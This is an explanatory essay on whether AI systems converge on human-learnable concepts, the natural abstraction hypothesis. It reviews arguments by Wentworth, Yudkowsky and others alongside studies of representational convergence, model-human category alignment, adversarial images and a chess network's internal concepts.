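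Yudkowsky's reply to the post is more moderate than his 2022 remark. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well when they serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a weaker match for concepts that concern actions, and the weakest for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand" and might instead sort problems by how well they yield to seven different methods. He thinks human values are also reflective, so a shared concept of electrons would offer little reassurance about them. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal.

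One commenter objects that people could learn what another species finds easy to understand by studying it from outside, without sharing its experience. This seems right, and it also applies to the AI's seven methods. If researchers could observe which problems each method solves, they might learn to predict the AI's categories, even if nobody had formed those categories before. Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason to expect unfamiliar reflective concepts, but not to expect that people would be unable to learn them.

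To illustrate a complete failure of natural abstraction, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic entities of modern particle physics. The model would include people, since they are made of such fields, but the AI would never reason about them as people. It could take an exam without knowing what the questions meant, by simulating the grader and writing whatever marks led to a high score. One reader objects that so capable an AI could surely work out human concepts if it needed them. Wentworth answers that it would have no reason to, because its simulation already predicts everything better.

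This mind lacks human concepts, but its own concepts aren't alien in the strict sense, because human physicists invented quantum field theory and students learn it every year. No human could carry out the simulation, though. The example shows that an AI could have a radically different ontology without having any inaccessible concepts. It also shows that the translation theorem may help little in practice. The temperature of a room is a function of the state of its quantum fields, but a person given only a list of field values would struggle to find that function.

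Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build such an AI, because simulating even a small object at that level takes an enormous amount of computation. A mind with limited resources has to summarize. This is probably the best argument for natural abstraction, and it also explains his exception for very large hardware, since a system with more computing power has to rely less on the summaries that people use.

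### Different sensors, different purposes

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when minds share concepts, it is mostly because they are alike. Suppose two otherwise identical systems explore the same world, one with a color camera and the other with a black-and-white one. Only the first will form the concept of blue. The post argues that for any concept, we could build a system that lacks it just by changing its sensors.

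The concepts a learner forms also depend on its purpose. The post describes a game in which a player moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and flips their colors. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white border around a black middle square. If both have too little memory to treat every pixel separately, the first will probably learn concepts for the top and bottom halves, and the second for the border and middle. A player with unlimited memory could store a separate instruction for each pixel and wouldn't need any of these concepts.

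Limiting the hypothesis to minds with similar sensors, surroundings, resources and goals could rescue it, but would reduce it to little more than the claim that similar minds think alike. Wentworth, replying to the post, accepts only the condition about surroundings. He thinks different sensors slow convergence without preventing it, and points out that people can't see infrared or radio waves but developed concepts of both as they became more capable. He says the hypothesis would be false if differences in goals or resources kept generally capable systems from converging. He expects there to be a limited set of natural abstractions in the world, of which a weak or specialized mind uses only some.

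The pixel game is too small to test this, because neither player needs general abilities. Another commenter suggests putting both players on one board. Each would then have to predict what the other will do, and would have a reason to learn the other's concepts.

Readers of the post also understand both players immediately, so the examples show only that minds may not share concepts from the start, not that one mind couldn't learn another's. The post mentions the dances honeybees use to tell one another where to find flowers. People needed years of study to understand these dances, which is a fair objection to the idea that convergence happens by default. But they did come to understand them, even though bees have quite different senses and goals.

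*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between these two. It compares shared concepts to the similar body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately because both animals need to swim fast. Squid hunt in the same sea but look nothing like sharks, partly because they have no backbone. Networks may likewise converge on a concept only if they share certain features, and a change in design could lead them to learn different concepts.

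The post's main example is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool with faint noise. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to be consistent. This made the classifiers much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, when an image of a cloud was altered so that it would be classified as a mountain, it gained a dark outline and the white of the cloud became snow. If a fixed limit of human thought kept people from seeing what an ordinary classifier detects, we wouldn't expect a change in the classifier's training to help so much.

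A reader of the post replies that the important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal. If so, the two hypotheses would make similar predictions for very capable systems. Their predictions differ more for current systems, whose concepts may match ours in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones.

### Do networks agree with one another?

According to Quanta Magazine (2026), several early studies of image models found that more powerful models represented images more similarly than weaker ones did. A 2021 paper named this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike.

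In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola turned the observation into the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They proposed that networks trained on different data, and for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In one test they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and compared image models, which processed the pictures, with language models, which processed the captions. For each item i, they found its ten nearest neighbors in each model and computed

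(number of neighbors that both models share) / 10.

Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest average score was only about 0.16. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, since each item has 1,023 possible neighbors. A score of 0.16 is therefore far above chance, but it also means that more than eight in ten neighbors differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether this disagreement is mostly noise or a real difference between the models.

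*Representational Convergence is not One Thing* notes that "the same representation" might refer to geometry, topology, neighborhoods or something weaker still. Whether two representations agree can depend on which of these is meant. For example, two maps of a city could show the same shops next to each other but differ in every distance.

EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that Maria Brbić and her colleagues there re-examined the hypothesis because they weren't sure what the similarity scores meant. They showed in 2026 that larger networks can get higher scores on some measures merely because they are larger. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the items, which destroys any real correspondence. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but the networks still tended to have the same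 items as neighbors. This suggests that different networks represent similarities between items in much the same way, but differ more in how they lay out the whole space.

Translation between models provides more impressive evidence. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator to turn one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole texts, into another's without showing it any text that both models had processed. The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true embeddings. In some tests the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without an error. This would hardly be possible if the models organized texts in unrelated ways.

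However, a translator between two models does not express their concepts in English. If both models had a concept that no human could learn, the translator could still map it perfectly from one model to the other. Results like these support convergence, but they would be just as likely if human-compatibility were false.

### Do networks agree with people?

In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with people, using psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people had sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories such as birds and furniture. When the researchers grouped the models' representations of the same words, the groups matched the human categories well above chance. But the models poorly reproduced differences within a category, such as people's judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The distance in a model between an item and its category name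 corresponded only weakly to these judgments.

Shani and colleagues also found that the models' groups compressed the items more efficiently than the human categories did. One explanation is that people use categories for much more than compression, for example to decide what to eat or what to run from. This fits the argument that concepts depend on purposes. But the result gives little reason to think that the models had concepts people couldn't learn, because it concerns details of familiar categories and relies on distances between representations, which are a crude measure of what a model knows.

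Networks that process images and sounds differ more from people. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activity at one layer as it processed a natural picture, then adjusted a noise image until it produced nearly the same activity. They then asked people which of 16 categories each synthetic image belonged to. People usually recognized the object in images matched at an early layer, but images matched at a late layer were often completely unrecognizable. The same thing happened with sounds. So the network's category for cats, for example, includes many images that no person would call a cat.

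The researchers then showed one network's images to other networks. The other networks often failed to recognize them too, and mostly had trouble with the same images that people did. The strange images therefore seem to reflect quirks of individual networks rather than an abstraction that networks share and people lack. They give us reason to doubt that a network's concept of a cat is the human one, but they aren't much evidence for alien concepts that are natural in Wentworth's sense.

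Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts in a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They trained simple classifiers to detect six ideas, such as control of the center, from the network's activity on positions that experts had labeled. In the early layers, the best method was right about 80 to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50 to 65 percent, not far above guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become increasingly alien closer to the choice of a move.

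A simpler explanation is that once a network has used control of the center to evaluate a move, it no longer needs to represent that concept separately, just as a person who adds up a bill may remember the total and forget the prices. To show that alien concepts had replaced the human ones, the researchers would have to find the alien concepts and show that people can't learn them.

Their other experiment provides better evidence of a mismatch. They collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in random order, and tested classifiers trained on ordinary chess. Accuracy for knight outposts, squares where a knight is hard to drive away, fell from about 84 to 72 percent. An outpost is the same thing in both games, so the network's version of it seems to depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces. People may have a milder form of the same problem,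 but they didn't give human players a comparable test.

### How much comes from human text?

Language models learn from what people write, so it would be surprising if they didn't pick up human concepts. Predicting the next word in a recipe, for example, requires a representation of what people mean by "simmer". Finding the same concept in a network trained on raw measurements of hot water would be much stronger evidence for natural abstraction.

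Color shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Huh and colleagues found that language models trained only on text arrange color words roughly as people perceive colors, with similar shades near each other. This supports Wentworth's view that minds with different sensors can still converge. But sighted people wrote the text, so the models may have learned how human vision organizes color rather than how any mind would.

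Using images only partly avoids this problem. People choose what to photograph, mostly things that interest them and are about their own size. The concepts of a network trained on such pictures could match people's because the pictures show the world from a human point of view.

Scientific models are a better test of convergence. Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty of them in 2025, including models trained on chemical formulas, atomic positions and proteins. The models represented small molecules in similar ways, and models that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they improved. Human prose can't explain these similarities, but people still chose the molecules and the methods of measurement. When the researchers tested structures very different from the training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. The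 study also didn't test whether chemists share the concepts the models have in common.

The chess network is one of the few cases that offer evidence on whether networks learn the same concepts as people. It learned from a chess program's evaluations, not chess books, yet classifiers could detect human ideas in its early layers. This modestly supports the view that a network can learn human-compatible concepts without human text, although the positions it trained on came from games between people.

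A more direct test would train two networks of the same design, one on weather forecasts written by people and the other only on pressure, temperature and wind readings. If the second network also developed something like the concept of a cold front, it couldn't have learned it from human text. Researchers could then give people teaching tests on the concepts that only the second network had.

### Where alien concepts are most likely

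In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo suggests that the answer depends on the kind of concept. He doubts that an AI that can already recognize dogs, tables or trees reliably will form stranger concepts of them as it improves, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. He expects theoretical concepts to diverge, since people keep replacing their own theoretical concepts. Our physics is very different from that of the ancient Greeks, though our concept of a dog has hardly changed. He also expects AI systems to invent specialized concepts for particular tasks, just as people invented the pawn while making up chess and would not have thought of it otherwise.

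Yudkowsky's guess about electrons is compatible with this, even though an electron is a theoretical concept, if Yudkowsky means theories that people already have and Del Rivo means ones that they don't. But people may still be able to learn a new theory. Physics students learn in a few years what took centuries to discover, and so far the AI proofs in mathematics seem to rely mostly on new connections between known ideas. Del Rivo's argument is therefore a good reason to expect many learnable concepts in advanced science, but a weaker reason to expect alien ones.

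Wentworth's reasoning suggests looking instead for alien concepts in domains where small details keep mattering. Short summaries work for a gas because the details average out, so a mind that ignores them loses nothing. In chess they may not average out. The queen sacrifice in one of AlphaZero's lines works with Black's pawn on h6 and fails without it, so a summary that left out one pawn could be wrong about the whole game. In such domains, the shortest adequate summary may be very long, and a large network could use it even if no person could. Long proofs and the folding of some proteins might be like this too. Even then, people may be able to break the summary into manageable steps.

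Language models are probably the worst place to look for alien concepts, because training on human text steers them toward concepts that people already share. Networks that learn from self-play or raw scientific measurements don't have this influence.
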